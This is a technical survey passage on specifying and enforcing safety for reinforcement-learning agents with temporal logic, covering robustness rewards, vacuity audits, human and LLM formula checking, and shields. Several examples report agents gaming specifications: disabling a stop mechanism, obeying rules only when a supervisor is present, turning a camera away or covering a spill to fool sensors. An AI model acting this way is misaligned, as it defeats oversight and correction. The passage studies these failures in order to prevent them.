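Most of the examples above are constructions. They prove that the wrong policy can earn a higher reward, but not that learners often end up with such a policy. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, and Bozkurt and colleagues, argue that a policy may accept occasional violations in exchange for large margins, but neither paper shows a trained policy that does this. The two-chain experiment involved actual learning, but in an environment built to cause the error.

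The clearest case from ordinary training is in the zone and button tasks of Shah and colleagues, where both robustness rewards failed. They report that the agents learned to optimize these rewards but did not learn the task. They plot only the task reward, which stayed at zero, so they don't show how much robustness rose. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1, in case negative values were hindering learning, made no significant difference to task performance.

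Robustness can rank the runs of such a task badly, because the "keep visiting" part depends only on the last step. For example, suppose the rule is "keep visiting red, green and yellow, and never enter blue". A run that visits red and green, avoids blue and stops in green, two metres from red and yellow, scores −2. Another run visits none of the three regions, goes five centimetres into blue and stops 1.2 metres from each region. It ranks higher, with a score of −1.2, although it made no progress and broke the safety rule. Rewarding transitions of the automaton, as CyclER does, avoids this ranking.

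The cart from the previous section that stayed on the left instead of going on to region B is another observed case of partial credit.

For tasks with a deadline, a monitor can expose exploits of this kind by counting how many test runs satisfy the exact formula, whatever reward the policy was trained on. This count is not available for tasks without an end, and the usual substitute, the number of accepting visits, can be misleading. One of the agents that Shah and colleagues trained on accepting visits alone completed a full round of red, green and yellow, then turned back the way it had come and made no obvious progress towards a second round.

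## When the formula is satisfied but the intention is not

Even a learner that finds the best possible policy can only satisfy the formula the designer wrote. Suppose a hospital robot has to come within a minute whenever someone presses a call button:

$$G(\textit{call}\rightarrow F_{[0,60]}\,\textit{arrive}).$$

A robot that parks in front of the button so that nobody can press it satisfies this formula in every run. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, where the formula holds only because the situation it governs never arises.

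Training on robustness can favour the vacuous solution. Under the delivery robot's slowing-down rule, the score at each moment is the larger of two margins: the person's distance beyond one metre, and the amount by which the speed drops below 0.3 m/s within five seconds. Speed cannot be negative, so a robot that stops for everyone it meets scores at most 0.3, while one that never lets anyone within five metres scores at least 4. The formula rewards keeping away from people in the same way for a robot that carries waste at night, where this may be fine, and for one that hands parcels to people, where it is not.

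### An audit of vacuity in learned policies

Engineers have checked fixed designs for vacuity since the 1990s. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied the idea to learned policies. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added an activation square, which obliges the agent to visit a reset square later:

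$$\varphi=F\,\textit{goal}\wedge G\neg\textit{hole}\wedge G(\textit{act}\rightarrow F\,\textit{reset}).$$

Two eight-move paths satisfy this formula. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square. To tell them apart, the audit replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into $G\neg\textit{act}$. If a run satisfies this stricter formula $\varphi'$ as well as $\varphi$, it did not need the reset. The policy's vacuity score is the share of its satisfying runs for which this is true. Since every run that satisfies $\varphi'$ also satisfies $\varphi$,

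$$V=\frac{P(\text{run satisfies }\varphi')}{P(\text{run satisfies }\varphi)}.$$

A score of 1 could mean that the policy avoided the trigger or that no policy could have reached it. The audit therefore computes the *environmental floor*, the lowest score any policy could have with a similar satisfaction probability. A second comparison subtracts the average score of other trained policies that do equally well on both the formula and the task.

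Bacchiani trained each agent with one of three rewards: the task's own reward, which ignores the formula; a single reward at the end of each run that satisfies the formula; or that end-of-run reward plus rewards for progress. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so nothing forces an agent to avoid the activation square. Agents trained on the end-of-run reward alone had vacuity scores 0.24 above those of comparable policies (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33), while agents that also received progress rewards scored 0.17 below (0.06 to 0.27). For the task reward, the interval included zero. The grid is deterministic, so each policy follows one path and scores 0 or 1. The averages imply that 44 of 50 agents avoided the activation square under the end-of-run reward alone, 28 of 49 under the task reward and 24 of 50 with progress rewards. A likely reason is that an untrained agent that steps on the activation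 square rarely finds the reset square afterwards, so the end-of-run reward alone mostly reinforces paths that avoid both.

Results varied across the other tasks. In Taxi, where a maintenance warning obliges the taxi to revisit a certain place, every trained policy avoided the warning. In OfficeWorld, an agent can collect coffee and mail in either order. For each order, about half the policies never used it, whatever the reward. In a water-tank controller, the agents trained on the formula almost always satisfied it and exercised the audited clauses every time. In the remaining five tasks, the choice of reward affected whether agents learned to satisfy the formula at all.

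| Task and measure | Task reward | Payment for satisfaction | With progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 colour grid: agents that learned to satisfy the formula | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9 colour grid: the same | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor: satisfaction probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe Interruptibility: agents that left the stop mechanism working | 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
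| Whisky and Gold: agents that always satisfied the formula | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Bacchiani sorts such results into six categories, including "invariance", which is for clauses whose role the environment fixes. Taxi is in this category because all its policies behaved alike. But every learner may have chosen the same easy route when others were available, and only the environmental floor can show whether the environment forced this behaviour.

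The audit also tests whether a clause influenced training. Bacchiani proves that the obvious experiment, weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the policies, can mislead. A policy that always satisfies the full formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both rewards. The two training runs may then produce different policies simply because the learner broke a tie differently. Such a change was possible in 4,526 places across 173 published specifications, but only 631 of the changes passed even basic checks, such as whether the result was trivially true. As a control, Bacchiani trained some agents to visit the activation square and others to avoid it, and their behaviour differed sharply. This shows that a well-designed comparison can detect an influence, although that is unsurprising when the objectives are directly opposed.

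All the environments are small enough for exact calculation. For a neural-network policy on a real robot, one would have to estimate vacuity from sampled runs, and the environmental floor would be much harder to estimate. The clearest effect of the reward on vacuity comes from a single grid, though Bacchiani repeated that experiment with other reward sizes, learning rates and a second algorithm. The score is also uninformative for a plain prohibition such as "never enter a hole". Strengthening it in the same way gives a formula that no run can satisfy, so every policy scores 0, including one that was never near a hole.

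### Repairs and how to get round them

One repair is to require the trigger to occur by adding $F\,\textit{call}$ to the hospital robot's formula. The robot can then answer one call and park in front of the button for the rest of the day. It can also press the button itself if it can reach it. For the delivery robot, the same repair adds $F(d_{person}\le1)$, which rewards it for approaching someone.

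Another approach is to test whether the clause matters and reward policies for which it does. In FrozenLake, an agent could earn this reward by stepping on the activation square just to visit the reset square. If the clause were "whenever there is a spill, mop it up", the robot would learn to make a spill to mop up, which is the behaviour Li, Vasile and Belta hoped temporal logic would prevent. The score also counts a whole run as non-vacuous after a single trigger, so a robot that answers one call and prevents ninety-nine others gets a perfect score of 0.

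Both repairs leave the trigger under the agent's control. Bacchiani recommends test scenarios that force the trigger to occur. For the hospital robot, a tester could radio calls at random times, which the robot cannot block by parking. This is much harder to game, and random calls during training also give the robot practice in answering them. A policy can still exploit any visible difference between tests and ordinary use. In the Absent Supervisor task, for example, the rule forbids a punishable act when the supervisor is away. Agents trained on two of the three rewards satisfied the rule in only half of their runs, presumably those in which the supervisor was present and the rule held vacuously. It therefore helps to count ordinary calls too, and to compare the number with what it was before the robot arrived.

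### Omissions, time bounds and sensors

The delivery robot is meant to collect its parcel before going to the dock, but its formula only requires it to come within ten centimetres of the parcel. A robot that drives to within five centimetres of the parcel at second 12, then turns round and goes to the dock empty, satisfies the formula with a positive margin. The designer can add that the robot must be carrying the parcel when it reaches the dock, but the robot might then drag the parcel through a puddle. Dharna and colleagues call such unwritten requirements "unarticulated constraints". Each addition fixes only an omission that somebody has already noticed, but it can still make a large difference. In the Safe Interruptibility task, the ordinary reward does not require agents to leave the stop mechanism alone, and 47 of 50 agents disabled it. No agents disabled it when the formula included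 this requirement and was used in the reward.

A rule with too long a time bound can permit the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 0.9 m/s when it comes within a metre of someone standing still. Its path within a metre of the person is at most two metres long, so it can pass at full speed in 2.2 seconds. It can then satisfy the five-second rule by slowing down at second 5, when it is already 2.5 metres beyond the one-metre circle. If the window is removed, so that the robot must already be slow whenever a person is within a metre, the rule becomes impossible to satisfy when a person steps out of a doorway half a metre from the moving robot. The window should be based on how quickly the robot can brake. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², slowing from 0.9 to 0.3 m/s takes 0.6 seconds and 0.36 metres, so a 0.6-second window is feasible and short enough to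 make the robot slow down while it is still near the person.

Some predicates depend on measurements that the agent can influence. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from people. It estimates $d_{person}$ with a forward camera, and the software returns 10 metres when it detects nobody.

| Behaviour | True margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at 1.2 m, facing the person | 0.7 | 0.7 |
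| Passes at 0.3 m, facing the person | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Passes at 0.3 m, camera turned to the wall | −0.2 | 9.5 |

Training on the measured margin teaches the robot to look away from people. When no one is in view, a better default is the shortest distance at which a person could be, given the last sighting. The robot then gains by keeping people in view, but it may also refuse to enter any room with a blind corner. Training also searches through many behaviours and may find one that a learned classifier misjudges. If a classifier decides from camera images whether the floor is clean, the robot can satisfy "eventually the floor is clean" by pulling a rug over a spill. An independent sensor that the robot cannot move or cover, such as a ceiling camera, can expose both behaviours, at least during testing.

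### Can people check a formula?

A reader might catch these mistakes before training begins. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could do this, using 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with an STL formula that limited the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

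The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

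Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors. They caution that their task was new to every participant, and that real mistakes have worse consequences than losing a 67-cent payment.

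People find related tasks easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. According to Siu and colleagues, this group did better than the capture-the-flag participants. The group was also fairly good at translating LTL into English, but made many mistakes translating English into LTL.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, asked whether people do better when they have to produce examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid" or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid".

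| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% |
| Examples required, no feedback | 66% |
| Examples required, with a monitor checking them against the formula | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50%. The exercise may even have encouraged the habit of stopping at the first success, since three winning trajectories are only weak evidence that a formula is valid, while a single losing one proves it invalid.

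Computers can produce the examples instead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses driving scenarios from an international standard in STL. The researchers used a tool called STL Debugger, which generates example signals for a formula. They found it useful even though they were trained logicians, but they did not measure its effect. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user never reads a formula. The program starts with up to millions of candidate formulas, shows the user runs that some candidates accept and others reject, and discards every candidate that conflicts with the user's label. In an example with a service robot, it identified the intended formula after 16 labels. It can only find a formula that is among the candidates, so it cannot learn a rule about the parcel being dry if no proposition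 records that.

### From English to STL

Language models can now write the formula from an English requirement. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts wrote for cars, drones, factory vehicles and smart homes. The best model got 89% right on the first attempt. Forty-three requirements lack necessary information, such as a threshold, so a model could get them right only by luck. These could account for most of the best model's 55 errors. The following mistakes come from smaller models.

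| Requirement | Formula produced | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| The blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. | $F_{[0,300]}\,\textit{closed}$ | The blind is closed at some moment. |
| At all times, either the service brake or the parking brake must be available. | $G(\textit{service}\wedge\textit{parking})$ | Both brakes are always available. |
| Whenever the car reaches the parking zone, the planner must become active within two seconds. | $G_{[0,2]}(\textit{zone}\rightarrow\textit{active})$ | The planner responds at once, but only during the first two seconds of the run. |

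All three are valid STL, so a syntax check would not catch them. Unit errors are also common, and one model turned fifteen minutes into fifteen seconds. *ReasonSTL* reduces this risk by having the model call conversion tools, for example to turn 10,000 feet into 3,048 metres. In its benchmark, 73% of requirements need at least one such calculation.

To detect errors of meaning, Ye and Yin translate the formula back into English. The back-translator is given only the formula, so it cannot silently correct the mistake. For the blind, it produces "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user rejects this and explains what is wrong, and the model tries again, for up to ten rounds in total. With this loop, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2%. On a smaller test, one of the strongest models reached 90% with a generic instruction to try again and 99.5% with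 specific feedback.

In these tests, three language models stood in for the user and voted on whether to accept each formula. They agreed with experts in 398 of 400 test cases. Experts also examined 634 formulas that the automatic loop had accepted and found five wrong. Real users tried the system on 40 requirements and, with the four strongest models, accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. But the expert audit did not cover the formulas that users accepted, and people may be less strict than the models that stood in for them. Ye and Yin simulated a lax judge by adding false acceptances at a rate of 10%. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.4% for one of the strongest models and from 76% to 62.5% for a much weaker one.

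These results are consistent with the capture-the-flag studies, where readers of English text did no better than readers of formulas. Checking whether two sentences mean the same thing is much easier than working out every behaviour that a rule permits. Back-translation can therefore confirm that the formula matches what the user had in mind, but not that the user's idea was sufficient. For example, a user who never considered that the robot might stay empty-handed will accept "the robot comes within ten centimetres of the parcel".

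### Explicit rules and false confidence

The usual alternative to a formula is a learned reward, typically a neural network trained on people's judgements of behaviour. A learned reward has no clauses that people could read, strengthen or trigger on purpose. A formula can be wrong in all the ways above, but each mistake is in a particular place and can be corrected without changing the rest. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a robot system that plans from STL. When the robot breaks a rule, the monitor reports which rule, when and by how much. The system builds its formulas from a fixed library of predicates so that every predicate can be checked, although the predicates' values still depend on the robot's perception.

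An exact rule can look more trustworthy than it is. "At least 0.5 metres" is a precise requirement, but the measured distance may come from a camera facing the wall. Similarly, a formula can be satisfied with probability 1 while a call button is blocked. The experts in the capture-the-flag study were overconfident, which suggests that training in logic offers little protection against this mistake.

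The argument that a formula can be audited is strongest when it does not depend on someone reading the formula and approving it. Programs can search for runs that satisfy the formula but that the designer would reject, and testers can force each trigger to occur. Neither method reliably finds a missing rule, because someone still has to recognize the unwanted behaviour. A learned reward may have an advantage here, since people who watch a robot leave without the parcel will give it a low rating even if nobody had thought to write the rule. Designers who use formulas can get much of the same benefit by having people watch the trained robot's runs, including those that satisfied every clause.

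## Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* sits between the policy and the motors and stops unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, whereas a monitor only reports violations and a penalty in the reward only discourages them. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that larger penalties reduced violations across five simulated tasks but did not guarantee safety. In one task, they trained an agent to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. The agent lost one point for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest, but the trained policy still did not always keep it bouncing.

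### Working backwards from the crash

Suppose a car drives along a row of cells at speed 3, with 7 free cells between it and a wall. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It must never hit the wall.

| Choice | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Blocks |
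| Hold speed | 3 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Allows |
| Brake | 2 | 5 | 1 | Allows |

If the car accelerates, it has three free cells left. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it uses all three at the next step and hits the wall at the one after, so the shield has to block the acceleration two steps before the collision. If the car holds its speed instead, it has four free cells left at speed 3, and the shield then allows only braking.

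Here a formula gives the answer, since stopping from speed $v$ takes $v(v-1)/2$ cells. For most systems there is no such formula, and an algorithm has to work backwards. It starts with the set $F$ of all states that do not themselves break the rule. It removes every state in which each available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the *winning region* $W$, the largest set for which

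$$W=\{\,s\in F:\ \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W\,\}.$$

In the example, the first round keeps the state "speed 4, three free cells", because braking leaves the car just short of the wall, still moving at speed 3. A crash is certain from that next state, so the first round removes it, and the second round then removes the speed 4 state that led to it. The finished shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in $W$.

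The words "every possible" make this a game against the environment, so the algorithm assumes the worst outcome of each action. Suppose the track is wet and a moving car may slide one extra cell per step. Holding speed 3 could then leave only three free cells, while stopping could take five, so the shield blocks holding speed as well. Braking is still safe because it leaves at least four free cells at speed 2, and stopping from there takes at most two cells.

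In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) connected this game to temporal logic and reinforcement learning. They built the game from two automata, one for an LTL safety formula and one for a simplified model of the environment, so the shield tracks the history the formula depends on. In one example, a controller operates the valve of a water tank. The level must stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add six litres before the controller can close it again.

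The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If the tank ever fills faster than 2 litres a second, which the model rules out, the game counts the run as a win for the controller, and the shield permits every action from then on. A shield also doesn't give the agent a task. A car can avoid the wall by standing still forever, so the reward still has to favour driving.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

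Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for finished controllers in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their shield passes on the controller's outputs unchanged until one would break the specification. A *k-stabilizing* shield may then overrule the controller for at most $k$ steps before returning control. For some specifications no finite $k$ is enough, even though a correct controller exists. Suppose a sorting robot must choose one of two conveyors at the start and keep using it, but its controller begins by selecting both. The shield has to pick one, say the left. If the controller then sends only commands for the right conveyor, the shield must overrule every command.

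For learning agents, Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both come from the same calculation, which yields the full set of permitted actions for each situation. The pre-shield offers the agent this set, while the post-shield uses it to check the agent's choice and pick any replacement.

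Pre-shields and post-shields therefore give the same safety guarantee, and the choice between them is practical. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a list of safe actions. A post-shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training, but it needs a rule for choosing which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

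Brorholt and colleagues compared pre-shields active during training with post-shields added after training. In their cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing.

| Shield | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 |
| Added after training, replacement chosen to lower the cost | 10,768 |
| Active during training | 6,912 |

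An agent that trains without a shield may learn to rely on a manoeuvre that the shield later forbids, and no choice of replacement action makes up for that. But the comparison changes both when the shield is applied and its position, so the advantage may come from training under the shield's restrictions rather than from filtering itself.

### Thresholds for risky actions

On a slippery floor, every useful action may carry some risk. A shield that permits only completely safe actions then blocks almost every action. A *probabilistic shield* instead computes, for each action, the probability that the run stays safe if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible.

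Suppose three actions have safety probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60. With a relative threshold of 0.9, the shield permits any action whose safety probability is at least 0.9 times the highest available. The cut-off is $0.9\times0.98=0.882$, so the shield permits the first two actions and blocks the third. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, so if the highest safety probability were only 0.50, the shield would still permit any action at 0.45 or above.

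The same number can make a shield much stricter when the rule compares risks. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield that permits an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk available. With $\delta=0.9$, the shield blocks the action whose probability of staying safe is 0.95, because $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ exceeds the lowest risk, 0.02. If some action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with nonzero risk.

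A third option is an absolute limit on each action's risk. The Tempest tool uses this rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) adds TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to the usual training software. The designer supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a limit. The tool computes the risk of every action in every state before training starts, and then acts as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action is within the limit, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. Writing the model is usually the hard part, so the library includes grid worlds for which it generates the model automatically.

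| Rule | Action at 0.98 | Action at 0.95 | Action at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety probability at least 0.9 times the best | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| 0.9 times the risk at most the lowest risk | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Risk at most 0.05 | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |
| Risk at most 0.01 | Permitted as a fallback | Blocked | Blocked |

### Small risks add up

Each of these checks assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but at that step the shield applies the same lenient check again. Suppose every step offers a completely safe action and a faster one with a 5% chance of an accident. The relative threshold of 0.9 permits the faster action every time, and so does an absolute limit of 0.05. An agent that takes it 20 times has a 64% chance of an accident, since $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields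 provably enforce the chosen threshold. This is true of each decision if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but it is true of a whole run only when the threshold is zero.

To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield must keep track of what the agent has done so far. One of Heck and colleagues' examples amounts to a robot that faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its route and can take two short cuts on the way, each with another 10% risk. The total risk is $1-0.9^2=0.19$ with one short cut and $1-0.9^3=0.271$ with both. If the limit for the run is 20%, the shield should permit the second short cut only if the robot skipped the first. The relative threshold permits both, because each one lowers the safety probability to exactly 0.9 times the best available.

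Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield, even one with perfect memory, can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. In a situation like the one in their proof, a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room, and each room has a harmless button and a button that causes an accident. The limit is 50%. A policy that would press the dangerous button in only the left room or only the right room has an accident in half of its runs, so it is within the limit. A policy that would press it in both rooms always has an accident.

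When the robot reaches for the dangerous button in the left room, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a safe policy, but if it blocks the button in neither room, it allows a policy that always fails.

Heck and colleagues respond with several shields that make different trade-offs. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations the shield cannot observe. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it permits the dangerous button in both rooms. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst and blocks the dangerous button in both rooms. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in their experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no risk. A *saturated* shield permits the dangerous button in only one room. It stays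 within the limit, and permitting any further policy would exceed it. Most environments have many saturated shields, and which one the designer gets depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the agent's choices.

The algorithm starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then adds choices that the agent has made or tried to make, one at a time. After each addition it recomputes the highest risk that any permitted policy could have, and it drops the new choice if that risk exceeds the limit. An online version does this between runs, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next run on. Updating during a run would be unsafe. A robot in the left room would be allowed to press the dangerous button there because the shield had not yet permitted the one in the right room, and a robot in the right room would be allowed to press its button for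 the same reason.

The table shows results for agents trained only on the task reward, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the risk of a run, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task | No shield | No risk tolerated | Per-step threshold | Built online | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery | 24%, all | 0%, 21% | 24%, all | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% |
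| Larger drone delivery | 91%, all | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 73% | 20%, 74% |
| Power management | 48%, all | 0%, 77% | 48%, all | 6%, 87% | 10%, 91% |

In two of the three tasks, the per-step threshold blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task, the threshold permitted more than the new shields did and the agent still stayed within the limit, but the method does not guarantee this.

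### When the probabilities are only estimates

These calculations require the probability of every outcome of every action, which designers usually have to estimate from data. Suppose a robot has tried an action 100 times without slipping. The best single estimate of the slip probability is zero, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. A shield that uses only the single estimate treats the action as having no risk of slipping.

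*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from such intervals. It replaces each known transition probability with a set of possible values and assumes that an adversary chooses among them. The shield must keep the run within its limit whatever values the adversary chooses.

Their shield gives each run a *violation budget*, which at the start equals the permitted risk $p$. Along with each action, the agent decides how much budget it will have in each possible next state. If the current budget is $y$ and the agent assigns $v(s')$ to next state $s'$, the shield permits the combination when

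$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible transition probabilities. No state may receive less than the shield's upper bound on the risk that is unavoidable there. In the two-room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and may then press the dangerous button only on the left. This avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the agent commits itself in advance and the shield no longer has to guess what it would have done in the other room.

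Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two theorems about this shield. The soundness theorem states that every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the safety formula with probability at least $1-p$, whatever the true probabilities within the sets. The optimality theorem states that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, apart from an error that depends on the accuracy of the shield's risk bounds and disappears when they are exact. The optimality theorem also requires, among other conditions, that the unavoidable risk at the start is strictly below $p$ and that the shield's simplified view of a run determines what happened in it. When the sets come from data, the safety guarantee holds with the confidence that all the intervals contain the true values at once, which was 95% in the experiments.

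The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Shields built on single estimates allowed high rewards but often missed the required safety probability when data were scarce. The robust shields met it wherever they existed. Rewards under them were lower at first, but with more data approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man with few samples, no robust shield existed because the worst case always exceeded the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single failure lowers the measured rate to 93%, and the evidence for very high safety probabilities comes more from the theorem than from the measurements.

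### A backup policy with a risk allowance

A shield can also switch to a backup policy. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a task policy maximizes reward while a backup policy only minimizes the risk of a violation. At each step, the shield computes the risk of taking the task policy's proposed action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this risk is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

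The allowances for all steps add up to at most $\epsilon$, the limit for the whole run. With a limit of 5% and 500 steps, each step can have an allowance of 0.01%. For runs without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest $\epsilon_t=6\epsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$, which sums to $\epsilon$ over infinitely many steps. Small risks then cannot add up to more than the limit, as they can with a constant threshold, but the agent also cannot carry unused allowance forward to take one large risk that would be worthwhile.

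Their theorem states that the risk over the whole run stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. As stated, this can fail because the starting risk and the allowances can add up to more than $\epsilon$. Suppose the limit is 5% over 100 steps, the first step has an unavoidable 4% risk, and each of the other 99 has an optional risk of just under 0.05%. The shield permits every optional risk, and the total comes to about 8.6%. Subtracting the starting risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing up the rest fixes this problem, which does not arise when the start is safe.

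The method has three modes. If the model is known, the shield computes the risks exactly and the guarantee applies from the first episode. Otherwise, the shield either estimates the transition probabilities from experience or learns the risk of each action directly. The guarantee then applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, or after the estimates have converged, and accidents can happen before that.

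Goodall and Belardinelli compared the known-model version of their method with ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among next states much as robust shielding does. Their method got higher rewards in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with bombs. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety probability in one task, by about the size of the statistical error. ProbShield's rewards were probably lower because its agent has to learn a good division of the budget as well as good actions, although in theory dividing the budget wastes less of the permitted risk.

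### Deadlines and continuous motion

If time moves in steps, a shield can handle a deadline by counting. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, and Goodall and Belardinelli required it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up:

$$G(\textit{diver}\rightarrow F_{\le30}\,\textit{surface}).$$

The automaton for this rule has 31 states, most of which just record how much time has passed. Combined with a learned model of the game, the method scored higher than the alternatives tested and kept the violation rate low. Its safety in this setting depends on how accurate the learned model is.

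Shields are harder to compute when positions and speeds are continuous, because the game has infinitely many states. Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into small cells and solve the game for the cells. An action is safe in a cell only if taking it from every point in that cell leads to safe cells. Checking this exactly is usually infeasible, so they simulate the action from a regular grid of points in each cell, which can miss a dangerous outcome. For the bouncing ball, a shield built with two points per dimension let an unsafe run through. With four points per dimension, they found no violation in a million runs of an agent that acted at random.

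A *control barrier function* needs no cells. It is a function $b(x,t)$ of the state and the time that stays at or above zero as long as the robot can still keep the rule. The controller only has to ensure that

$$\dot b+\gamma b\ge0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. While $b$ is large it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it cannot fall any further.

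Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to enforce STL deadlines for reaching moving targets. Their function measures spare time. If $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the distance to the target, $w$ the target's top speed, $u$ the robot's top speed and $e$ the largest disturbance, then

$$b=\tau-\frac{D+w\tau}{u-e}.$$

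Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has 60 seconds to reach a charger 20 metres away. The charger can move at 0.3 m/s, and wind can push the robot at 0.2 m/s. In the worst case the robot has to cover 38 metres at 0.8 m/s, which takes 47.5 seconds, so $b$ is 12.5 seconds. If the robot stays where it is, it can wait 12.5 seconds before it must set off if the charger drives away at full speed during the wait, or 20 seconds if the charger stays still.

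At each step, the shield finds the smallest change to the policy's velocity command that satisfies the barrier condition. When there are several targets, an algorithm first puts them in a feasible order. It then computes the spare time for each target, allowing for the trips to all the earlier ones, and the shield uses the smallest value.

When the speed limit makes the condition impossible to satisfy, the shield relaxes it to $\dot b+\gamma b\ge-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as small as possible. Multiplying by $e^{\gamma t}$ and integrating shows that a run that starts with $b\ge0$ always keeps $b\ge-\epsilon/\gamma$. Yüksel and colleagues interpret this as a limit on lateness. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, for instance, the robot arrives at most five time units late. But the shield chooses $\epsilon$ during the run, so the theorem doesn't give a maximum delay in advance unless $\epsilon$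 has a separate limit.

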